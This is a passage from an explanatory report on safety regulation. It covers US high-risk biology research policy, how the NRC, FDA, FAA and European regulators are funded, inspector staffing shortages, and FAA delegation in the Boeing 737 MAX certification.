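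A project that only has the potential to meet the definition can still receive money after several checks. The lead scientist declares in writing whether the project might meet the definition. If so, the scientist and a committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits and plan changes to keep the work outside the ban. A single national review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

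Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the policy as a shift from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. The consequence test can cover new organisms that a list would miss, but it is harder to check because it depends on how people judge likelihood. The policy counts an outcome as potential if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", and excludes outcomes they consider possible but "highly unlikely". It gives no figure for either phrase, so two virologists who agree that an experiment has a 1 in 200 chance of making a virus spread more easily could reasonably disagree about which phrase applies. The FAA, by contrast, attaches a figure to "extremely improbable".

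Even the ban involves judgement, because a footnote calls for weighing a project's possible contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out too lenient or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to frighten researchers away from all work on infectious disease. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports both views and adds that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

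The incentives support Gronvall's concern about the policy's effect, whatever its intention. A scientist who declares a possible problem faces months of review, and one who wrongly denies it risks five years without federal money, so the safest choice is to study something else. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported a related objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which warned that stopping broad categories of research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks. This objection is strongest for ordinary work on treatable diseases and weaker for an experiment that could start a pandemic, where one accident might do far more harm than the research could prevent.

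Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish instructions for applying the policy. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still advised institutions to watch for the instructions. The suspended projects were to stay on hold until NIH had set its own requirements.

The policy also leaves the old gap in coverage. An institution that takes federal life-science money must report dangerous work that it funds from other sources, but a wholly private laboratory is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation.

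In November 2026 the White House issued a separate policy on companies that make DNA to order. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers that use software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to check orders for dangerous sequences. NIST will also try to get dangerous orders past the suppliers. Screening DNA orders is one of the few parts of biosecurity where a regulator can measure performance directly, by counting how many disguised orders the software misses.

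But private buyers are exempt again. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, notes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". NTI wants Congress to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that applies to every supplier, and hopes this will happen early in the next Congress, which starts in January 2027.

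A third bill, the Risky Research Review Act, would create an independent board to oversee high-risk life-science research. A Senate committee approved it 11 to 2 in July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). The tracker in AIP's *Risky Research Review Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later vote. Any of these bills that does not pass before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

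### Compliance without a measure of risk

The best argument for procedural goals is that the Asilomar participants could use them immediately. If they had insisted on a yearly probability of an epidemic, they would have had to invent the number or wait for data from accidents. With a procedural goal, they could tell a laboratory to filter its air, and an inspector can check a filter in minutes.

A laboratory can follow its safety procedures perfectly and still miss a serious danger. In 2015 the US Army discovered that its Dugway laboratory in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that it believed it had killed with radiation. A Pentagon review found that staff at the Army's laboratories appeared to have followed their own protocols, but the protocols did not reliably kill the spores and the tests could miss survivors. A later Army investigation also criticised Dugway's managers,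 but following a faulty protocol more strictly would not have solved the problem.

A good safety record doesn't prove that laboratories are safe enough either, just as it doesn't for reactors. If a country's 200 level 3 laboratories went 20 years without causing an outbreak, the record would still be compatible with an average of one outbreak about every seven years. Nobody would call that rate safe enough for a pathogen that could kill millions.

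Procedures were the right choice in 1975, when little was known about the risks, but after 50 years lack of knowledge is a weaker reason to rely on them. The Asilomar participants asked for research into whether their barriers worked and for regular reassessment. Smaller failures, such as torn gloves and broken fans, are common enough to count, and a risk assessment could use those counts the way reactor analysts use counts of pump failures.

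NIH has now proposed to collect more of this information. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would replace the guidelines and extend coverage to natural pathogens. The policy would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that takes NIH money. Institutions would report serious incidents within 24 hours and later publish the full reports. A new national centre would analyse incidents and near misses. NIH would promise not to punish institutions for near misses they report voluntarily, as long as nobody was infected and nothing escaped into the environment.

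This is similar to how airlines share safety data, and it would be a substantial improvement. But to calculate failure rates from the reports, the centre would also need data on how many hours people work at each containment level, and the draft's reporting rules cover only incidents. Public comments closed in October 2026, and NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

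## Where oversight bodies get their money

Under the American policy on DNA orders, NIST tests suppliers only if it has the money. Most regulators have more secure funding, usually from more than one source. Some depend on appropriations, which are funds a legislature grants to an agency, usually for one year. Others use cost recovery, charging the companies they oversee. Each method gives regulators and companies different reasons to be quick, thorough or careful.

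### Five ways to pay a regulator

A legislature decides an appropriation every year, often late. The NRC's budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2025 became law on 23 January 2026. An agency funded this way gains nothing financially by pleasing the companies it oversees, but it has to keep legislators content, and they may see little reason to pay to prevent accidents that have not happened.

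A regulator that charges by the hour usually sets the rate itself, under rules laid down in law, and bills for the time its staff work. The company pays after the work is done. It can save money by submitting a complete application, but the regulator loses no money if the review takes longer.

A yearly levy divides a sum among all licensed companies or their products. The regulator normally calculates each share, and the money arrives on a known date. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) emailed its latest invoices to drug companies on 18 August 2026 and required payment by 1 October, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The income is dependable because no single decision changes the levy. But a careful company pays as much as a careless one unless the levy varies with risk, and every company has a reason to lobby for a smaller total.

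Companies pay an application fee when they ask a regulator for a decision, so the income depends on how many apply, even if the fee is fixed. In fiscal 2024, the FDA collected 25 percent less from drug applications than it had estimated, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The fee is normally the same whether the answer is yes or no, so the regulator earns nothing extra by approving a particular product, though it does have a reason to keep applicants coming back.

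With an earmarked tax, the legislature sets the rate and puts the revenue into a fund reserved for a specific purpose. Airline passengers who pay a ticket tax, for example, have no influence over the approval of a particular aircraft. The drawback is that revenue depends on ticket sales, although an airliner needs the same inspections whether it is full or half empty.

### How the NRC works out its fees

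The NRC combines hourly charges with a yearly levy. By law it must recover about 100 percent of its budget from fees, after leaving out certain items. The calculation for fiscal 2026, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), begins with the total budget and subtracts those items:

$971.5 million − $152.6 million = $818.9 million

Taxpayers cover the excluded part, which includes $20.6 million for international work on nuclear exports, $14.4 million for general homeland security and $13.7 million to exempt nonprofit educational institutions from fees. Companies and other licence holders therefore pay about 84 percent of the NRC's whole budget. Congress must still approve the full amount each year, even though fees recover most of it.

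The agency first charges for work that benefits a particular company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. The hourly rate for this work has to cover $361.3 million in pay for the staff who do it, plus $427.6 million for supporting staff and overheads. The NRC expects to have the equivalent of 1,582 full-time employees doing direct work, for an average of 1,481 hours each after leave, training and administration. That makes about 2.34 million hours:

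$788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours = $337 per hour

The rate was $318 a year earlier. The costs it covers fell by about 3 percent, but the NRC lost the equivalent of 121 direct staff, mainly through a federal resignation programme and other voluntary departures. If the number of hours had stayed the same, the rate would have dropped to about $307. An agency that loses reviewers can therefore become more expensive per hour, because it spreads its overheads over fewer hours.

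The NRC expects service fees to bring in $188.2 million. It collects nearly all the rest through annual fees, of which power reactors owe $527.6 million:

$527.6 million ÷ 95 reactors = $5.554 million per reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual fee for each operating power reactor was $5.879 million in fiscal 2025, including $325,000 for spent fuel storage. The calculation covered only 94 reactors, so the return of the Palisades plant in Michigan to operating status lowered the fee for each of the others by about $59,000. A closure would raise the fee for those that remained.

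Under this arrangement, a plant owner who needs little attention from the NRC saves on hourly charges, but efficient licensing saves the industry as a whole almost nothing. The NRC forecast a drop of $15.5 million in service fees from power reactors, partly because its staff had found quicker ways to review licence renewals. Unless Congress also cuts the budget, the NRC has to recover that money through the annual fee.

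Companies developing advanced reactors have paid a lower rate since October 2025, under a law called the ADVANCE Act. Their rate covers only the pay of staff who work directly on reactor safety:

$282.8 million ÷ 1,831,405 hours = $154 per hour

At this rate, a 20,000-hour review would cost $3.1 million instead of $6.7 million. Taxpayers pay the overheads this rate leaves out, $19.4 million in fiscal 2026, so the discount does not raise the fees of existing plants. But it makes the NRC more dependent on Congress for money to review the designs it has the least experience with.

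The same rule introduced fixed caps on fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. President Trump's 2025 order called for caps to enforce deadlines that the NRC will set in a separate rule. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors, objected that the proposed caps were based only on past costs and did not take into account fairness or the public value of the work, which federal fee law allows the NRC to consider.

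A fee cap protects applicants from paying for a slow reviewer, but it also removes part of the penalty for submitting a poor application. If a difficult design takes more hours to review than the cap covers, the NRC will presumably have to charge the extra cost to other licence holders, get the money from Congress or end the review early.

### Britain, Europe and the US aviation fund

Britain's ONR comes closest to full cost recovery. It bills nuclear operators mainly for its inspectors' time and related costs, and a small government grant pays for work it cannot charge to anyone. An operator that disputes a requirement therefore also pays for the time inspectors spend on the dispute.

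The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) funds different types of work from different sources. Manufacturers pay for the certification of their aircraft, at prices set by the European Commission, while a contribution from the EU budget pays for work such as drafting rules. This makes sense because a manufacturer benefits directly from a certificate, while passengers have at least as much interest as manufacturers in what the rules require.

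The Airport and Airway Trust Fund, which Congress set up in 1970, provides most of the FAA's money. The taxes that support the fund include 7.5 percent of the price of a domestic ticket and charges on flight segments, international travel, freight and fuel. Most of the FAA's budget goes to air traffic control and airports, and less than a tenth to safety oversight. American manufacturers generally do not pay the FAA for certifying their aircraft.

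The budgets below are not all from the same year, and those for ONR, EASA and the FAA are round figures.

| Regulator | Budget | Share paid by industry |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | $972 million (fiscal 2026) | 84 percent |
| ONR | Roughly £100 million (2023–24) | More than 90 percent |
| EASA | Somewhat over €200 million (about 2023) | About two-thirds |
| FAA | About $20 billion (fiscal 2024) | Few direct fees, mostly taxes on flying |
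| FDA, drug reviews only | $1.76 billion (fiscal 2025) | 77 percent |

The aviation taxes are reserved for the trust fund, but the FAA cannot spend them without Congress's approval, and Congress must renew the taxes every few years. In July 2011 Congress let them lapse for two weeks during a political dispute. The FAA sent nearly 4,000 employees home without pay, and the government lost roughly $400 million. Many airlines raised their fares by the amount of the missing tax and kept the money. In 2020 Congress suspended most of the taxes to help airlines through the pandemic, and later moved $14 billion of general revenue into the fund.

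### Drug-review fees since 1992

The FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Drug companies and patients' groups wanted faster decisions, and the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between them, Congress and the agency. Companies would pay for more reviewers, and the FDA would aim to decide nine out of ten applications by a deadline. The average had fallen to 19 months by 2001. Because the money and the deadlines arrived together, the drop does not show how much each contributed.

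The FDA's original deadline for deciding on a standard drug application was 12 months. After a 1997 law, it was shortened to 10. Priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, have a six-month deadline. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods now begin after a 60-day check that the application is complete. The FDA usually meets these targets. Among new drugs and biological products submitted in fiscal 2024, it decided 38 of 40 priority applications on time and 27 of the 29 standard ones that had come due, according to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

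In fiscal 2027, the FDA charges $4,600,753 for a full drug application and an annual fee of $416,857 for each eligible product on the market (RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*). An application that doesn't need clinical data costs half as much. The FDA may waive fees, for instance for a small company's first application, and drugs for rare diseases are often exempt. In fiscal 2025, these exceptions covered about 43 percent of applications, counting each half-price one as half.

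The FDA's levy on drug companies is meant to supply 80 percent of the agency's income from drug fees, and application fees the other 20 percent, which keeps the total fairly steady. In fiscal 2024 a surplus from the levy almost exactly offset a shortfall in application fees, and the FDA collected within 0.2 percent of its target. The agency also pools the money, so a company's payment does not go to the people reviewing its drug.

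Congress wanted the fees to add to public money rather than replace it. The FDA may collect and spend them only if it meets three conditions each year:

- Its general appropriation for salaries and expenses must be at least as large as in fiscal 1997, after inflation.
- Congress must specify the amount of the fees in an appropriations act.
- The FDA must spend at least as much appropriated money on drug reviews as in fiscal 1997, again after inflation.

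The drug industry's trade association, BIO (2026), cites this principle when it argues that fees increase the total resources available. That is true, but the minimum has fallen far behind the size of the programme. In fiscal 2025 the FDA had to spend at least $288 million of appropriated money on drug reviews, and it actually spent $399 million. The public contribution could therefore have dropped by 28 percent without endangering the fees. The FDA spent $292 million in fees over the programme's first five years and $1.36 billion in fiscal 2025. Because the minimum rises only with inflation, it prevents Congress from withdrawing its 1997 contribution but does not stop industry's share from growing.

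The conditions attached to user fees can also shift cuts onto other work. When the House drafted its fiscal 2026 budget, FDA employees worried that, to meet its minimum spending on reviews, the agency would have to cut programmes not funded by fees, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*.

The fee law expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out the agency's performance goals, and Congress uses the letter when it writes the new law. The latest proposal, for fiscal 2028 to 2032, would let the FDA extend a review deadline once at its discretion (Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026)). It would also halve the application fee for drugs that had at least one early clinical trial in the United States (RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements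 in commitment letter*). At the 2027 fee, the discount would be worth $2.3 million. It would reward companies for where they run their trials, which has little to do with the cost of reviewing the results.

### Approvals just before the deadline

No law forces the FDA to meet its review deadlines, but missing them could put the next renewal of its user fees at risk. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes how this encourages the FDA to decide by the deadline. Late decisions are easy to count and any loss of funding would come quickly, whereas the damage from a hasty approval is uncertain and may take years to appear. Once a drug's review has missed its deadline, it can no longer help the FDA reach its yearly target, so the agency has less reason to hurry.

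In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The originally reported rates were 14 percent for these drugs and 3 percent for others.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the results. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline. If so, an approval near the deadline would be weak evidence of a rushed review. But only 28 percent of the drugs in Carpenter's corrected data were in that group, so the two sides evidently classified them differently.

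Carpenter admitted that the team had missed four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, and accused the FDA of missing many too. In the corrected data, 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had received such a warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of 226 others (KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

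Those percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so small disagreements about which drugs to count can change the comparison a lot. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11 percent and 7 percent, and the threefold difference would shrink to less than twofold.

The 2012 study used more data and separated the effect on timing from the effect on safety. The evidence on timing is strong. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Priority drugs submitted before the fee law showed no such peak.

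To assess safety, the researchers compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Approval in the last two months before a deadline more than tripled the odds of a new black box warning and raised the odds of a safety withdrawal nearly sevenfold. They suggested that reviewers might be cutting short final discussions about labels and how to manage a drug's risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, three critics from the FDA, wrote in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link). For example, a drug with worrying side effects might keep reviewers busy until the deadline and also need a stronger warning later, even if nobody rushed. When the three critics corrected the data and added plausible variables, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant.

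Deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA drug approvals, but it is still uncertain whether they made the approved drugs less safe. The critics worked for the FDA, which is a reason to read their analysis carefully but not to dismiss it. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledge that faster access to good drugs might outweigh the safety effect, even if it is real. The proposed one-time extension would be a sensible precaution in either case, since reviewers with an unresolved question could use it instead of approving the drug in a hurry.

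The NRC now intends to combine fee caps with fixed deadlines. A cap limits what each applicant pays, whereas the FDA risks losing support for a whole programme. Both arrangements put financial pressure on the agency to finish on time, so the NRC would be wise to record from the start whether reactors approved close to a deadline need more corrections later.

### Does industry money capture the regulator?

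When Congress passed the drug fees, critics warned that the FDA would become too dependent on the companies it was judging, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) recounts. Such dependence risks regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Fees of all kinds now provide about half of the FDA's annual budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*.

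The deadline studies test the effects of deadlines, which can be separated from fees. Congress could attach the same deadlines to an appropriation, or let the FDA collect fees without any deadlines. The studies are often treated as evidence of capture, but they did not compare companies that paid more with companies that paid less, or examine whether reviewers favoured them. The stronger evidence of influence is the negotiation held every five years, in which companies that can offer a billion dollars a year in fees help decide what the agency promises in return. Patients' groups are also consulted, but they have no comparable sum to offer.

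Experience in other industries suggests that charging fees to the companies it oversees does not by itself make a regulator lenient. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation gets nearly all its money from nuclear operators, and John Fingleton's taskforce on nuclear regulation criticised it for demanding too much of them. Hourly billing may even encourage excessive checking, since the operator pays for the time spent on every extra question.

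The FAA, on the other hand, charged Boeing little or nothing for certifying the 737 MAX. A House committee investigation found in 2020 that FAA managers had several times overruled the agency's technical experts at Boeing's request. An agency can become too close to a company because it relies on that company's expertise, or because politicians want the company to succeed. These few cases count against the simple idea that whoever pays the regulator controls it, but they don't rule out a moderate effect of fees.

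The opposite danger, that legislators will cut or delay the money, is much better documented. The US government shut down for 43 days in October and November 2025 because Congress had not passed a budget. The FDA could use leftover fees to keep reviewing existing applications, but it could not accept new ones that required a fee because Congress had not yet authorised that year's fees. In 2022 Congress did not renew the drug-fee law until the day it was due to expire, and the FDA had to draw on its reserves and plead with companies to pay quickly (Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*). These cases show that budget disputes interrupt a regulator's work, but it is harder to show how many accidents or unsafe products result.

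Fees also give less protection from political decisions than their supporters suggest. The NRC lost staff to the federal resignation programme even though companies pay for most of its work. Collecting fees does not ensure that an agency will spend them on reviews. In fiscal 2025 the FDA collected $77 million more in drug fees than the year before but spent $17 million less. Its fee-funded operating costs, which include contracts, fell by a third, and its reserves grew by $117 million.

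A reserve is still worth having. The FDA aims to keep 10 to 14 weeks' worth of drug fees and had about 11.5 at the end of fiscal 2025. It may soon need them, because its authority to collect the fees ends in September 2027 unless a new law extends it, as FDA's *PDUFA VIII* explains.

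## How many staff a regulator needs, and what happens when it has too few

Safety regulators spend most of their budgets on staff. In the part of the FAA that oversees airlines and aircraft makers, pay and benefits made up 83 percent of spending in fiscal 2025, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* (2026). Laws usually require regulators to have "adequate" or "sufficient" staff without giving a number. An agency can calculate how many people it needs from the work it expects to do, but it may be unable to hire them.

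### The workload formula

The basic calculation is simple:

staff needed = (tasks per year × hours per task) ÷ productive hours per person

Productive hours are what remains of a working year after holidays, training and administration. ICAO's *Methodology for detecting needs and analysis of HR Calculation in technical areas* (2022), a template for national aviation authorities, assumes 234 eight-hour days, of which inspectors spend 80 percent on planned work:

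234 × 8 × 0.8 = 1,498 hours per inspector

The NRC uses almost the same figure, 1,481 hours, when it works out its fees. At that rate, a 20,000-hour review of a reactor design would occupy 13 or 14 people for a year.

The ICAO template also estimates how long it takes to certify a new airline. Five people working seven hours a day need up to 123 days, even when the applicant is experienced and nothing goes wrong. That comes to 4,305 hours, or nearly three inspectors for a year. (ICAO's own total is 4,727, because of a slip in the last line of its sum.)

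Take an invented authority that oversees 20 airlines. It inspects each one 12 times a year, and every inspection takes 25 hours with preparation and follow-up. It also expects one new airline to apply:

(20 × 12 × 25 + 4,305) ÷ 1,498 = 6.9

The authority needs seven inspectors if it inspects each airline 12 times a year, but only five if it does so six times a year. The formula doesn't show how many inspections are enough. Somebody has to decide that first, ideally from a safety goal and an estimate of how much risk each inspection removes.

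A quicker method is to look at how many staff other countries have. ICAO's *CAA HR Toolkit* lets an authority compare its inspector numbers with those of states that have similar aviation industries. ICAO rightly calls this comparison a starting point, because a shortage will look normal if all the similar states are short of inspectors too.

### Work that the formula misses

Yearly plans don't include accidents and surprise applications, so the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 ARO.GEN.200(a)(2) Management System*, recommends reserving some of each inspector's time for unforeseeable events. If the invented authority reserved a tenth, it would need eight inspectors instead of seven. Eight would still be too few if a second new airline applied, because the basic requirement would rise from seven to ten. The authority would then have to make the applicant wait or take inspectors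 away from existing airlines.

The formula also treats every hour as interchangeable, although an expert on cabin safety can't inspect an engine. United Airlines has more than 2,000 engines, and the FAA had two inspectors to oversee the work on them, one of whom was due to retire in 2026, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. An office could have enough inspectors in total and still lose its only expert on a critical system when one person resigns.

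A regulator has no past hours to put into the formula for a task that nobody has done before. The FAA, for example, expects to regulate routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, and specialists use their judgement to adjust its staffing forecast for such work. Familiar tasks can also change. In *Staffing Standards for Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2007), the National Research Council expected inspectors' workload to depend partly on how much maintenance airlines sent to outside companies and abroad. An airline that moves its repairs overseas may need more inspection even if it buys no more aircraft.

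Even accurate records of the hours staff have worked can understate how many staff a regulator needs. If inspectors have been skipping visits because they are too busy, the records will leave out the time those visits would have taken, and a regulator that bases its forecast on them will remain short of staff.

### The FAA's staffing model

Congress wanted to know whether the FAA's method of estimating how many inspectors it needed was sound, so the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, studied the method. The council recommended a complete overhaul. The existing model could not predict the effects of having too few inspectors, and its data had not been validated.

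The FAA introduced a new staffing model in October 2009. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, examined it in *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (2013). The FAA reported results from the model six times between April 2010 and January 2013, with estimates of the national shortage ranging from 389 to 935 people in a workforce of about 4,000.

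The results for individual offices were even less stable. The office that oversaw Delta Air Lines appeared to have 44 people too many in July 2011 and 63 too few six months later. In between, inspectors updated a neglected database, which raised the number of Delta maintenance sites with training records from 13 to 69. Inspectors at eight of the 28 offices the auditors contacted said they did not delete an airport from the records when an airline stopped flying there. The hours per task came from a 2008 survey.

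FAA officials did not trust the model enough to use it when asking Congress for money. For fiscal 2012 they requested 112 more positions, although the model showed a shortage of 463. The following year they requested none, although it showed a shortage of 389. This was understandable but risky, because some of the shortages were probably real. At one office the model showed a shortage of 34 inspectors. Managers there generally agreed, and inspectors said they could not do enough inspections to assess their airlines' risks. The FAA had not looked into such cases because it trusted the model so little.

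A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found improvements, but the FAA still had no measures of how accurate its forecasts were. The agency also used the model to produce only a single national figure, which could help Congress set a budget, but managers could not use it to decide which office needed the next inspector.

Each year, the FAA now calculates the average time per activity from staff time records and multiplies it by the number of activities it forecasts for each of the next ten years. This is much better than relying on an old survey. But the model estimates the staff needed to continue "the same level of effort", so it cannot show whether that effort is enough.

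The forecasts leave out many employees. An inspector general's audit in September 2026 found that 10,808 of the FAA's 44,979 employees held jobs classed as critical to its mission or to public safety but were not in any workforce plan, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026). They included airport safety inspectors, although the plan covers other inspectors in the same occupation. The FAA said it prepares only the plans the law requires.

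### Legal duties to provide staff

International law requires governments to staff their aviation regulators properly. Qualified technical personnel are one of the eight "critical elements" of safety oversight in ICAO's manual for governments. States must set minimum qualifications for people who do safety work and give them initial and refresher training, according to ICAO (2022). ICAO's auditors also check whether each authority has a way to ensure it has enough staff. European Union law requires national aviation authorities to have "a sufficient number of personnel" with suitable qualifications and experience (EASA, *ARA.GEN.200 Management system*).

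The nuclear rules are similar. The IAEA's main safety standard for governments, GSR Part 1, calls for enough competent staff for the number and type of facilities a country regulates. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty, requires each member country to give its regulator adequate "financial and human resources".

None of these rules contains a number or a formula, and they can place the duty on an authority that doesn't set its own budget. In ICAO's Africa and Indian Ocean region, qualified staff is among the elements states have implemented least, so the duty alone doesn't produce inspectors. But it lets the head of an agency take a workload calculation to the finance ministry and argue that a smaller budget would break the law.

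### When the money is there but the people are not

The FAA needs inspectors and engineers with years of experience, and airlines and manufacturers want the same people. The average new employee in its aviation safety organisation is 46. Government pay scales limit how closely the agency can match private offers. It pays some inspectors a $25,000 bonus to take a job in a hard-to-fill location and stay for three years. That is about $8,300 a year, which won't make up for a large difference in salary.

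Recruitment is also slow. The FAA calls a position hard to fill if it has been vacant for more than six months, and initial training can take another 15 weeks. In fiscal 2025 it gained permission to hire inspectors on the spot, without the normal competition. The NRC can also hire some specialists directly, and pay them more, under the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

Politicians can limit hiring even when an agency has the money. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to plan to hire no more than one employee for every four who left, with exemptions for work such as public safety. A limit can also apply to one kind of expert, as in a proposal for CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre.

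### Staff losses in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce led to layoffs at the FAA in early 2025 (PBS News' *How DOGE’s cutbacks at the FAA could affect aviation safety* (2025)). In fiscal 2025 as a whole, more inspectors and engineers left the agency than joined it. The engineering figures below come from AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers* (2026).

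| FAA staff, fiscal 2025 | Hired | Lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety inspectors | 338 | 424 | −86 |
| Safety engineers | 60 | 91 | −31 |

The FAA plans to expand from 4,086 inspectors to 4,888 by fiscal 2035, and from 728 engineers to 810, AVweb reports. It intended to hire 351 inspectors in fiscal 2026. The plan assumes that an average of 292 will leave each year, far fewer than left in 2025. If departures continued at the 2025 rate, the FAA would have 73 fewer inspectors after a year, even after hiring 351.

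The NRC lost a larger share of its staff. Its fiscal 2026 fee calculation included 121 fewer direct positions than the previous year's, a drop of 7 percent. Trump's 2025 order on nuclear regulation required the NRC to cut staff as part of a reorganisation, but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow. Larger licensing teams may speed up new licences, but existing plants need inspectors too, and experienced reviewers who resign are hard to replace at any salary.

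### Inspections by video

An inspector general's audit of United Airlines, published in February 2026, found that a third of the inspector positions in the FAA office that oversees the airline were vacant (Behm, 2026, *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*). Because of the shortage, the office carried out fewer inspections and lost much of its knowledge of the airline.

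When the FAA lacked staff or travel money, it sometimes inspected remotely, although its own policy was to postpone an inspection that needed somebody on site. Yamat (2026), in *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires, audit finds FAA isn’t*, reports that inspectors told auditors their managers had instructed them to do the work virtually. The records show a postponed inspection as overdue, but they count a virtual one as done even if the camera did not show a worn part.

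The FAA also uses inspection results in the risk models that help it decide where to inspect next. Behm, then the acting inspector general, warned that these models do not account for the extra uncertainty of virtual inspections. An understaffed office might therefore send its few inspectors to the wrong places.

United had several maintenance-related incidents shortly before and during the audit, including a tyre that fell off an airliner leaving San Francisco in March 2024, two months before the audit began. The audit does not show that more inspectors would have prevented these incidents, and airlines are primarily responsible for their own maintenance. The FAA agreed with most of the auditors' recommendations and promised to act on them by the end of 2026.

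### Delegation

A regulator with too few experts usually delegates checks to a company's own employees or to a private body. At the end of 2025, the FAA had 8,452 individual "designees", including engineers who approve designs and doctors who examine pilots. It had also authorised 72 organisations, including Boeing, to run departments that do this work.

Delegation speeds up routine approvals and relies on the manufacturer's engineers, who know the aircraft better than any outsider could. The FAA's 728 engineers could not check every part of every new design themselves. But the engineers who sign for the FAA depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents in this role reported undue pressure.

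The regulator must also keep enough expertise to judge the work it has handed over. The 2021 audit found that the FAA's staffing model counts the hours inspectors spend supervising designees but not the work the designees do. The FAA therefore cannot use the model to tell Congress how many people it would need to take that work back.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an airliner Boeing had been building since the 1960s. Its larger engines sat further forward and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

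On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing another 157.

The FAA divided the approval of the aircraft into certification plans, and early in the project it delegated 28 of the 87 plans to Boeing. The inspector general reported in 2020 that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of 91, and that Boeing's employees were responsible for much of the work on MCAS. About 1,500 people at Boeing acted on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 staff.

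Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic, according to a House of Representatives committee. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement alone, without simulating the sensor failure that caused it. On the Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, that failure also shook the control column and set off other warnings.

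Boeing assumed pilots would cope with an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight, so it rated the hazard "major" on the severity scale. A single failure is allowed to cause a major problem, so the design could rely on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the hazard "catastrophic", the FAA's rule against single failures would have prohibited that design.

Boeing later made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

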